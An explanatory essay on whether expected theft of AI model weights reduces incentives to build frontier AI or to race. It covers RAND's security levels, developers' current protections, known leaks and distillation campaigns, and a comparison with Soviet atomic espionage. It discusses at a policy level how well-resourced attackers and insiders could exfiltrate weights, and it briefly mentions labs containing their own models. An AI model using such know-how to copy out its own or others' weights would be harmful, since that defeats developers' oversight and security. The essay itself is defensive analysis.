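# Whether Stolen AI Models Undermine the Incentive to Develop Them

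## The argument and the terms it uses

An advanced AI model costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy. A finished model is a set of numbers in a computer file, and whoever has the file can run the model on suitable chips. A company or state that pays to develop a model may therefore soon face a rival running the same model without having paid for it. Some people conclude that theft makes AI development less worthwhile. If the advantage disappears once somebody copies the file, developers have less reason to spend the money, and states have less reason to race towards the most powerful systems.

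If the fear of theft holds back AI development, guarding models better would speed it up and might make competition between states fiercer. This is awkward for people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI, since most of them want developers to improve their security.

### What training produces

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a "weight", which is set during training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with advisers from more than 30 countries, divides this process into stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights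 to reduce errors in the output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, or solutions to mathematical problems that a program can check. The data, skilled labour and compute (chips and running time) for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

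This spending produces the model weights, the list of final values when training stops. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, put their size at terabytes for frontier models, the most capable in existence at the time. A handful of ordinary hard drives can hold that much data.

Producing a model's weights takes far more than using them. To reproduce the weights independently, a rival needs the training compute, the data and the algorithmic improvements. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. Someone who already has the weights needs only the architecture and some inference compute. The architecture is the arrangement of the network, which engineers fix before training begins. An engineer can memorize it, and a thief may be able to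 infer it from the structure of the weights. Inference compute is the chips and time needed to run the model. RAND estimated its cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. At that price, the $78 million reported for training GPT-4 would pay for processing more than fifteen trillion tokens, or nearly twelve trillion words.

Model weights are what economists call a non-rival good, meaning that one party can use them without leaving less for anyone else. A developer whose weights are stolen still has the original and can keep selling access to it, so it loses only exclusive use. How much that loss matters depends on appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that the innovator captures before others copy it. The developer bears the whole cost of training regardless of that share.

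The model is only one part of the system a company sells. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A thief who takes the weights does not get the rest of the system, but does escape the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The weights file also does not contain the know-how that went into training the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that this knowledge is scattered across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The argument here concerns the theft of weights, which is a different act from stealing those insights.

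### Theft, distillation and open release

Weight theft, strictly, means obtaining a copy of a model's weights without permission. The thief may be an intelligence service that breaks into a network or an employee who leaves with a drive, but either way the thief gets an exact copy of the model. A rival can also acquire a model's abilities without taking any files, and public discussion tends to conflate the two cases.

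In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" so that it learns to imitate the teacher, which requires no access to the teacher's weights. Bengio and colleagues describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used outputs from its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, reportedly for about $10,000, excluding V3's pre-training. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but a company can also distill a competitor's by sending it questions in bulk, as any customer might. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of running such campaigns against four American developers' models, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The distiller gets a different model with some of the teacher's abilities, and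 has to supply and train the student itself.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls the result an open-weight model and distinguishes it from open-source software, because the developer often withholds the training data and code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. Publication is irreversible because copies circulate indefinitely, and users can retrain the model until its built-in safeguards no longer work. In both respects a release resembles a leak, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. But unlike the victim of a leak, a company that publishes its weights has chosen to give them away, presumably because it expects to gain something.

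### Two extremes and a puzzle

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many contributors write about risks from AI, Peter Jordan presents the argument by imagining two worlds. In one, anyone can easily steal any model that a developer trains. Training a model then brings no profit or military advantage, because everybody has the model almost as soon as its developer does. Nobody has much incentive to pay for training, and it makes more sense to wait and copy a model that somebody else has paid for, which economists call free riding. Jordan's one exception is that a rich enough group might fund the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as philanthropy, if it believed that everyone would benefit. AGI is roughly an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

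In the opposite case, nobody can steal a model. Whichever company or country reaches AGI first keeps it and could essentially dominate everyone else. Writers on strategy call this degree of superiority a decisive strategic advantage. The incentive to invest and race is therefore huge.

The real world lies somewhere in between. Jordan thinks that states could almost certainly steal models from any of the three biggest developers, that organised criminals and rival companies possibly could, and that most private individuals could not. Each improvement in security reduces the number of parties that could steal a model and compete with its developer for profit or power, which makes investment more attractive. Jordan sets aside misuse, the danger that a thief uses the model to cause harm, and grants that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about that.

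Jordan then asks why investors had put $40 billion into OpenAI, since nobody should be putting serious money into building an AGI if several governments would steal it immediately and the theft would wipe out most of the return. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) announced that sum on 31 March 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion. But Smith reported in *OpenAI’s latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed* (2025) that the plan was to raise up to $40 billion by the end of the year, with $10 billion available immediately. Investors have remained enthusiastic, and OpenAI (2026) closed a round of $122 billion exactly a year after the first announcement.

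Jordan finds it just as mysterious that anyone pays to develop a model and then publishes it. Chinese companies in particular have taken to doing this, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Jordan does not claim to have the answer and ends the post by asking readers for one.

### What theft does to a race

Jordan's reasoning depends on whether the return from a model covers the cost of training it. A related argument depends on the difference between winning and losing, which matters most in an arms race. In an arms race, two or more states each build up a military capability because the others are doing so. Each gain by one state gives its rivals a reason to add more, so all of them may spend heavily without any becoming safer.

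*Increasing Model Weight Security Might Incentivize Racing*, a short post by David Mathers from 26 March 2026 listed on the EA Forum's *Information security* page, considers a race to AGI in which the loser can steal the winner's weights. Because the winner will not be the only state with AGI for long, winning is worth less and losing is less bad. Better security widens the gap between the two outcomes again, which could strengthen the incentive to race. Mathers presents this as one plausible effect of better security, and does not claim that it is likely or that security is harmful on balance.

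A little arithmetic shows how the two halves combine. Suppose a state values being the only holder of AGI at 100, its rival's being the only holder at 0, and both having it at 40. Without theft, 100 points hang on who wins. Now give the loser an even chance of copying the winner's model at once. Winning is then worth 70 on average (half of 100 plus half of 40) and losing is worth 20, so only 50 points hang on the result. In general, if *p* is the chance of theft, *W* the value of winning outright and *L* the value of losing outright, the stake is

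(1 − *p*) × (*W* − *L*).

The value of both having AGI cancels out because that outcome is equally likely after a win or a loss. The stake is zero when theft is certain, as in Jordan's world without security, and is the full *W* − *L* when theft is impossible.

When one state secures its models, both states have a stronger reason to win the race. If the first state makes its weights impossible to steal while its rival's stay as exposed as before, winning is now worth 100 to the first state and losing is still worth 20, so its stake rises from 50 to 80. For the rival, winning is still worth 70, but losing is now worth 0 because it can no longer steal the winner's model, so its stake rises from 50 to 70.

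The numbers are invented, of course, and they treat every successful theft as immediate and complete.

### The five premises

Something in this reasoning must give way, or hold only in part, if investors who know about the danger of theft keep paying for models. To find out where, it helps to write the steps down separately:

1. Developers cannot reliably prevent theft.
2. A copy is as good as the original.
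3. The thief's copy stays valuable long enough to cancel the developer's lead.
4. Developers invest for the sake of that lead.
5. So expected theft lowers investment and weakens arms races.

The word "reliably" matters in premise 1 because a developer that stops nine attempts and misses the tenth has still lost its weights. 80,000 Hours' interview with a RAND researcher, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, describes many ways a thief could get in, from human insiders to sophisticated attacks on suppliers. The premise also needs to specify the thief, since weights that are safe from criminals may not be safe from a foreign government.

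Premise 2 is trivially true of the numbers in a model file, since a copied file is identical to its source. But the argument also requires the thief to get as much use out of the model as the developer does. This depends on chips and on absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, equipment and organisation that a recipient needs to use acquired technology. Premise 3 involves the developer's lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A theft might cancel that lead, shorten it, or leave most of it intact.

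Premise 4 concerns developers' motives. If a developer wants a model for a purpose that does not depend on being ahead of rivals, the model serves that purpose just as well after a rival gets a copy.

The last line is the conclusion, and it contains two claims, one of which could be true without the other. Companies could cut their spending while governments kept racing with public money. The conclusion also concerns the theft that developers expect, since a widespread belief that security is weak could discourage investment even if no thief ever succeeded. A theft that nobody foresaw may ruin an investment, but it cannot have discouraged anyone from making it.

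"Developers" in these premises covers parties who want different things. RAND separates the commercial motive for protecting models from the national-security one, and the motives for building them can be divided the same way. A company wants revenue, so a theft hurts it to the extent that someone uses the copy to take its customers, which a foreign intelligence service running the model in secret may not do. Investors want a return on their shares, which depends on the company's earnings and on what later buyers will pay for the stock. A state may want security or superiority over its rivals, so the theft that matters to it is one by a hostile power, whether or not anyone makes money from it.

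*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on whether rivals should compete to build AGI first, makes a more cautious version of the argument as it applies to states. Cyberattacks, or merely the threat of them, can keep a leader from rushing ahead and so make a large capability advantage harder to reach. Even operations less ambitious than stealing weights may substantially reduce its lead. The paper acknowledges that developers might learn to prevent such attacks, perhaps with the help of AI, and treats the balance between attack and defence as unknown. It concludes that a decisive strategic advantage may be less likely than advocates of racing suppose, which should "modestly lower" the expected benefit of racing against an opponent who holds back. In the paper's revised payoff table, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that gives the best result whatever the other side does.

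## Whether theft of model weights can be prevented

Good commercial security will probably stop a criminal gang from stealing a model's weights, but probably no developer can yet stop a major intelligence service that makes the theft a priority. The first premise, that developers cannot reliably prevent theft, is therefore most plausible for major intelligence services, which are the thieves who matter most in an arms race.

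### Five levels of security

The security of model weights is usually measured against the levels set out in a 2024 RAND study led by Sella Nevo. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and worked out what a developer would need to stop each class. Each of the resulting security levels, SL1 to SL5, includes the requirements of the levels below it.

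| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
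| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

RAND claims less for SL5, its highest security level, than for the levels below it. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers its level is meant to stop, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the attackers at that level, so even a developer that reached SL5 would have no guarantee against theft.

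SL5 is hard to reach because it requires stopping a very well-resourced state attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of anything public and access that their government has built up over decades. The document is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the leading AI companies.

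Against such an attacker, RAND recommends keeping weights on a completely isolated network, except when the model is serving customers, and surrounding them with eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. The exception is a serious weakness, because a company that sells access to a model has to connect it to its customers. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would take new hardware and probably help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

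Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. AI chips on the market rely partly on the computer around them for protection, and their makers exclude physical attacks from their security claims. Limits on moving data out of the secure area might prevent developers from training one model across several sites. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Chipmakers and builders need years to deliver what SL5 requires, so the task force wants work to start now. It hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to it within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to keep the same option open.

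The task force mainly has in mind a developer whose models have begun to automate AI research. Such a model's value would come increasingly from work inside the company, so disconnecting it from the internet would lose the developer less revenue than disconnecting a chatbot would.

### Where the developers stand

Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies broadly at SL3. This outside estimate fits what Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published about its own security. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

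"Most attackers" leaves out the most dangerous ones. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of the companies' plans, notes that Anthropic's security standard excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusions to cover all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's assessment on ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders and states using novel attacks, and that the company says no frontier developer, itself included, is currently secure against them.

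Other developers' commitments are at least as cautious. Google DeepMind recommends roughly SL4 once humans have largely dropped out of AI research, and SL3 for systems slightly short of that point. AI Lab Watch objects that these are only recommendations, with no details to make them credible. OpenAI has said that its protections scale with its models' capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists weight security as a common element.

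Security may also arrive too late for the models that need it most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for any developer whose models can automate the work of large research teams, but the company says it cannot commit to this on its own. It thinks its models could plausibly reach this point as soon as early 2027, but its programme to harden its internal systems runs until July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

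By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would reduce productivity, but it had done little work on the matching physical protection. It planned to run some models in isolation soon. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of earlier targets, records that the company had postponed part of this project from May to September to free staff for more immediate security work. If all the projected dates hold, models that automate research could exist a year or more before SL5 is available to protect them.

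### The pessimistic case and Brundage's reply

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomer" for anyone who thinks that developers cannot protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees with this view but accepts much of the case for it. Attackers need to succeed only once, and they can try through any of a company's many suppliers or through employees who might be spies or give in to coercion. Governments with far more experience have also failed to keep attackers out. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US government, and Iran could not prevent sabotage at its Natanz enrichment plant despite very serious efforts.

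Security also slows down research. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can help improve the model, and if teams keep their ideas from one another, fewer people can spot mistakes. Brundage thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company that halved its research speed to prevent theft could therefore lose its lead even if its weights were never stolen.

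Events in 2026 gave some idea of how much tighter security can delay AI development. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, while it tightened controls on its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pausing the company's riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies were trying to contain their own models rather than keep thieves out, but containment and theft prevention call for some of the same restrictions on networks and access. Their willingness to accept delays suggests that competition does not altogether rule out security measures that slow development.

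Brundage responds to the pessimists by proposing to protect less. He suspects that guarding most research ideas would cost too much because they leak so easily in conversation. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, protecting such ideas from the most capable states would require measures including isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

Weights are easier to defend. They fill terabytes, and hardly anyone needs direct access to the file, since even the developer's own researchers can query or adjust a model through a controlled interface. A developer could therefore lock the weights in a data centre, let only certain kinds of traffic through at a limited rate, and require several people to approve any transfer. Brundage compares this to protecting the private cryptographic keys that secure the internet. Some would be worth billions of dollars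 to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people depend on them.

Brundage argues that the weights are worth protecting even if the ideas behind them leak, since the value of ideas is that they help people make better weights or get more out of them. A rival who learns the ideas still has to find the chips and pay for the training, so it still matters who has the best weights.

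This is a good argument for trying, but it does not show that anyone has succeeded. A cryptographic key is tiny, while a popular model has to run on many chips. Anthropic's August risk report, according to ai.rud.is, warns that the number of targets grows as new computing sites open with uneven security. Some of RAND's experts considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others thought they would hamper legitimate users without stopping thieves.

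Brundage's standard is that stealing a model should cost much more than recreating it. This standard gets harder to meet as training gets more expensive. He cites a reported cost of about $1 billion for Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Natanz, and expects training runs to exceed that. A state willing to spend $5 billion training a model would save money by stealing it for $1 billion, so the developer's defences have to improve just to keep theft unattractive.

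### The record so far

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state or criminal group breaking into a leading developer and stealing a frontier model's weights. Weights have leaked, however. The two cases RAND had in mind are a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

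Other incidents exposed secrets but no weights, as far as anyone has disclosed. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, cites a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system and the case of a former Google employee charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in March 2026 security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open.

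A more serious incident followed in April, when contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic gained access to several of its models. They could use one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, though Anthropic had released it only to selected users. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic shut the contractors out within 90 minutes of finding out, and they never had the weights.

Headlines make the record of weight security look worse than it is. The campaigns described in Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*, for instance, used distillation and did not take Claude's weights.

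The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A company that sold a stolen model would risk exposure, whereas an intelligence service could use one secretly for years, so the lack of known cases is better evidence against commercial theft than against espionage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 specialists, who consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI capabilities. Some of its authors work for a firm that sells AI security services, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

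### Whether AI helps the thief or the defender

AI models can now do much of a hacker's work, which affects any scale that sorts attackers by skill. In September 2026 CyberScoop reported Anthropic's conclusion that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. The company based this on misuse of its own models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes attackers who can work faster and reach more targets with fewer resources.

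If Anthropic is right, a developer that built its defences to stop the criminals of 2024 may now face criminals with skills that RAND expected only from states. States still have advantages that an AI model does not supply, such as money, trained spies, legal power over companies on their territory and access to equipment before it reaches the buyer.

Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair their own weaknesses. OpenAI's Aardvark, an AI agent that searches code for flaws and proposes fixes, has found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Leading developers have an advantage because they can use their newest model on their own systems before anyone outside the company has it. But a repair protects only the systems where it is installed. Gekker and colleagues add that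 AI now writes code so quickly that new flaws may spread faster than reviewers can catch them.

Industry forecasts tend to favour attackers. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that many developers' safety frameworks anticipate capabilities that could give attackers an advantage over defenders. Anthropic's August risk report also warns that AI capabilities are improving faster than defences.

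These forecasts mostly concern computer systems in general, and weights may be easier to protect than most. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on the flow of data out of the area that holds the weights, which should prevent theft even when other protections fail. An AI that finds software flaws can help a thief break into the system but cannot raise that limit. It would be much more useful against a developer that still relied on ordinary software to guard its weights.

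### A probability and a delay

Since no developer can guarantee safety and no thief can count on success, it is more useful to ask how likely a theft is and how long it would take. RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed with a given method, and RAND noted that the overall chance rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

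1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Suppose that a state makes one attempt a month, each with a 5 percent chance of success. It has a 26 percent chance of getting the weights within six months, 46 percent within a year and 95 percent within five years, and the average wait is 20 months. If better security cuts the chance per attempt to 1 percent, the chance of success within six months falls to 6 percent and the average wait grows to 100 months. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent, because a developer that catches an intruder learns from it and an intruder who gets halfway may be able to stay there.

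Security can also delay a thief who has already broken in. If a model fills four terabytes and only ten gigabytes a day can leave the data centre unnoticed, copying it takes 400 days. By then the developer may have discovered the intruder or replaced the model.

The number of attempts can also change. Specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues rated a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority, since a government that fears retaliation may try less often. Anthropic, however, expects stealing weights to become comparatively more attractive as it closes off easier ways to get at a model's abilities, including distillation.

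The argument about incentives depends on the chance that a model is stolen while it is still worth stealing. In the earlier formula for the stake in a race, (1 − *p*) × (*W* − *L*), *p* should therefore be the chance of theft within that period. If the developer's advantage from a model lasts six months, *p* is 26 percent for the state in the first example, even though that state would almost certainly get the weights within five years.

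## Copying a model compared with acquiring nuclear material

Writers on AI and national security often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. But the two technologies differ in how much work remains after a theft. A government that steals a bomb design still has to produce the nuclear material, which is most of the work, while one that steals a model's weights already has the product of the most expensive step.

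### Rival and non-rival goods

Plutonium is a rival good, meaning that one party's use of it leaves less for everyone else. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. If a thief takes 40 kilograms from a state that has 100, the thief can make five bombs and the state can make seven instead of twelve. The theft doesn't increase the total number of bombs the two can make, and if the thief gives some of the plutonium to an ally, the thief has less left to use.

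The design of a bomb, like a model's weights, is non-rival, meaning that a thief can give copies to others and still keep one. One theft can therefore create any number of new holders, although a state that stole the weights to get ahead of its rivals would have good reason not to share them.

Stolen model weights are closer to being usable than a stolen bomb design. The design explains how to assemble material that the thief may not have, while the weights are the finished model, so the thief does not have to repeat the training. The chips that run the model are rival goods, so the number the thief has limits how much work the model can do at once. Someone who stole only a description of the training method would be in a position much closer to that of an atomic spy.

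Model weights are non-rival, meaning that one party's use does not prevent another's, but their theft can still reduce the owner's advantage by strengthening a rival. The theft of plutonium does the same and also leaves the owner with less material.

Economists also ask whether a good is excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. Weights in a well-guarded data centre are non-rival and excludable, like a secret recipe. Non-rivalry alone does not remove the incentive to invest, because a developer that can keep others out can charge for access. In Jordan's imagined world without security, the incentive disappears because developers cannot keep anyone out.

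### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make.

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which is no use as bomb fuel. Only about 0.7 percent is the lighter uranium-235. The two are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass. Modern plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges. Each machine raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so the gas must pass through long chains of them. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on monitoring AI training, points out that the types of centrifuge used to make reactor fuel can also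 make weapons-grade uranium if operators run them for longer and arrange them differently.

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. A reactor produces it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then has to dissolve the highly radioactive spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically.

Most of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, went into producing nuclear material. Even afterwards, the United States had very little of it. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), one American war plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves. At the end of that year, the country had about seven. It had the designs, plants and experts to make more, but not enough material.

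Outsiders can also monitor the production process. Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe in *AI and the A-bomb* that few states can enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on an industrial scale, and that moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders attracts attention. Knowledge of how to build the plants spreads more easily. The engineer A. Q. Khan used what he had learned in the Dutch civilian nuclear industry to become a leading figure in Pakistan's weapons programme, but Pakistan still had to build and run the plants.

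### How inspectors notice missing plutonium

Because material that leaves a store is no longer there, the owner can detect a theft by taking stock. Inspectors compare what a plant should contain with what they find:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant begins the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should have 210 kilograms left. If inspectors find 202, the missing 8 kilograms would be enough for a bomb.

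Real measurements are less exact. A plant that handled 5,000 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1 percent could not rule out a loss of 50 kilograms. The IAEA therefore combines its accounts with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

The IAEA's comprehensive safeguards have a good record at the sites they cover. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a covered facility. When North Korea accepted these safeguards, the first inspections showed that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. But the safeguards can miss material that never enters a state's accounts. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that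 the basic safeguards did not detect, so the agency later sought wider powers to inspect undeclared sites.

This kind of stocktaking does not work for files. If a thief duplicates a developer's only copy of its weights, the developer still has that copy, and the formula gives zero. The developer has to catch the copying as it happens or find evidence of it later, in computer logs or in a rival's products. Ansari notes that the size of frontier models may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect.

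A state can discover that plutonium is missing and adjust its plans. If its AI model is copied without its knowledge, it may keep racing to protect a lead it no longer has. An undetected theft therefore does not weaken the incentive to race, even if it has already destroyed part of the advantage the state is racing to gain.

### Soviet atomic espionage

The Soviet Union's theft of American atomic secrets is the best-documented case of a state copying a rival's most valuable military technology. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's employees, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

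Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled the Nazis to Britain, joined the project as part of the British contribution. A Soviet intelligence cable of April 1945 records that he had supplied data on the electromagnetic separation of uranium-235. Ted Hall, an American physicist who offered his services to the Soviets at 19, also reported on separation methods. Both men passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Russell McNutt supplied plans from the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and David Greenglass handed over a physical piece of the bomb's triggering mechanism.

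Alan Nunn May, who worked on the Canadian side of the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviets 162 micrograms of uranium-235 and data on a reactor. A bomb needs well over a hundred million times as much uranium-235. Soviet spies could copy documents by the thousand, but they could not smuggle out useful amounts of nuclear material.

The Americans also published a good deal. Within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, the government released the Smyth Report, a detailed official history of the project. Officials thought that citizens of a democracy should know about the bomb, and that the Soviets would soon learn most of the contents anyway. They also wanted a clear line between what former employees could discuss and what they had to keep secret. The report left out important details, but according to the historian Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the Soviets found it useful as a guide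 to separation methods, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of newly drafted engineers.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, cared most about guarding advanced technical secrets. His critics thought a rival could save more time by knowing the general outline of what had worked. Gordin judges the critics more right than wrong.

Stalin decided to copy the American approach as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. His scientists had strong reasons to avoid experiments of their own, since the programme's leaders could expect to be executed if the first test failed. They had the design from two separate spies, which reassured them that it was not a trap set by American intelligence.

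The stolen design also helped the Soviets cope with a shortage of uranium. The United States and Britain had set out to buy up the world's supply, and Groves claimed in December 1945 that the two countries controlled 97 percent of world output, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. The Soviets had poor ore, and separating enough uranium-235 from it for the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, would have been slow and expensive. It was easier to use the ore in reactors to make plutonium.

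Plutonium does not work in the simple design, however. It needs an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. The amount of plutonium needed falls with the square of its density, so doubling the density cuts the amount to a quarter. Making the explosives squeeze evenly from all sides is difficult, but the spies had delivered a solution. Stolen knowledge helped the Soviets get around the Anglo-American attempt to keep the material from them. A state short of chips might benefit in the same way from stolen training methods that used its chips more efficiently.

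The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, more than four years after the spies' reports of spring 1945 and the original test. Historians disagree about how much time the reports saved. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway estimates that without the reports the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, about two to three years later. He stresses that they could use the stolen information because they already had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry. Gordin leaves open whether the information saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked and adapted it so laboriously, but he grants that it spared them a lot of uncertainty.

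Holloway's estimate is an expert's judgement, because nobody can observe how the Soviet programme would have gone without spies. Spying still seems likely to have saved the Soviets some time, because checking a design that works is usually easier than inventing one.

Even a small saving of time may have had large effects. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the Americans would intervene. By 1950 he was willing, partly because he expected Soviet nuclear weapons to deter them, according to the historians John Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev. If the Soviet bomb had come two years later, the Korean War might have started later or not at all.

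### What the espionage case implies for stolen weights

The Soviet Union stole a bomb design but then spent years obtaining uranium, building reactors and extracting plutonium before it could use the design. Someone who steals a model's weights can skip the equivalent work because the weights are already a finished model, so the nearest nuclear equivalent would be duplicating a finished bomb.

The case is a better guide to the theft of research ideas, since the thief still has to do the expensive part. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord draws on it to predict that a leading AI project's key ideas would leak and its rivals would stay close behind, even with security like that at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory.

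The prospect of losing its monopoly did not stop the American programme either. In a September 1945 survey, 90 percent of Americans thought the country could not keep the secret for long and that others would soon build the bomb. After the Soviet test ended the monopoly, President Truman responded in January 1950 by ordering work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

The Manhattan Project does not show that theft has no effect on investment. The United States began it during a world war, for reasons that had little to do with how long a monopoly might last. Many of the people in charge also expected the monopoly to last much longer than it did. From November 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years, and Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's confidence in early 1946 to Groves. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected a Soviet bomb much sooner,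 as did the physicist Leo Szilard, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case. The early decisions therefore cannot show how Truman would have acted if he had expected to lose the monopoly within four years.

Zaidi and Dafoe report that many Americans expected their country to keep its advantage in nuclear research, production and delivery for decades, even if the Soviets got the bomb. In January 1946 Groves told Congress that if there were to be atomic weapons, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". People who think this way keep investing after a rival copies their first weapon, because they want to stay ahead of the rival. This counts against the claim that expecting theft lowers investment, at least for a state that sees its security at stake.

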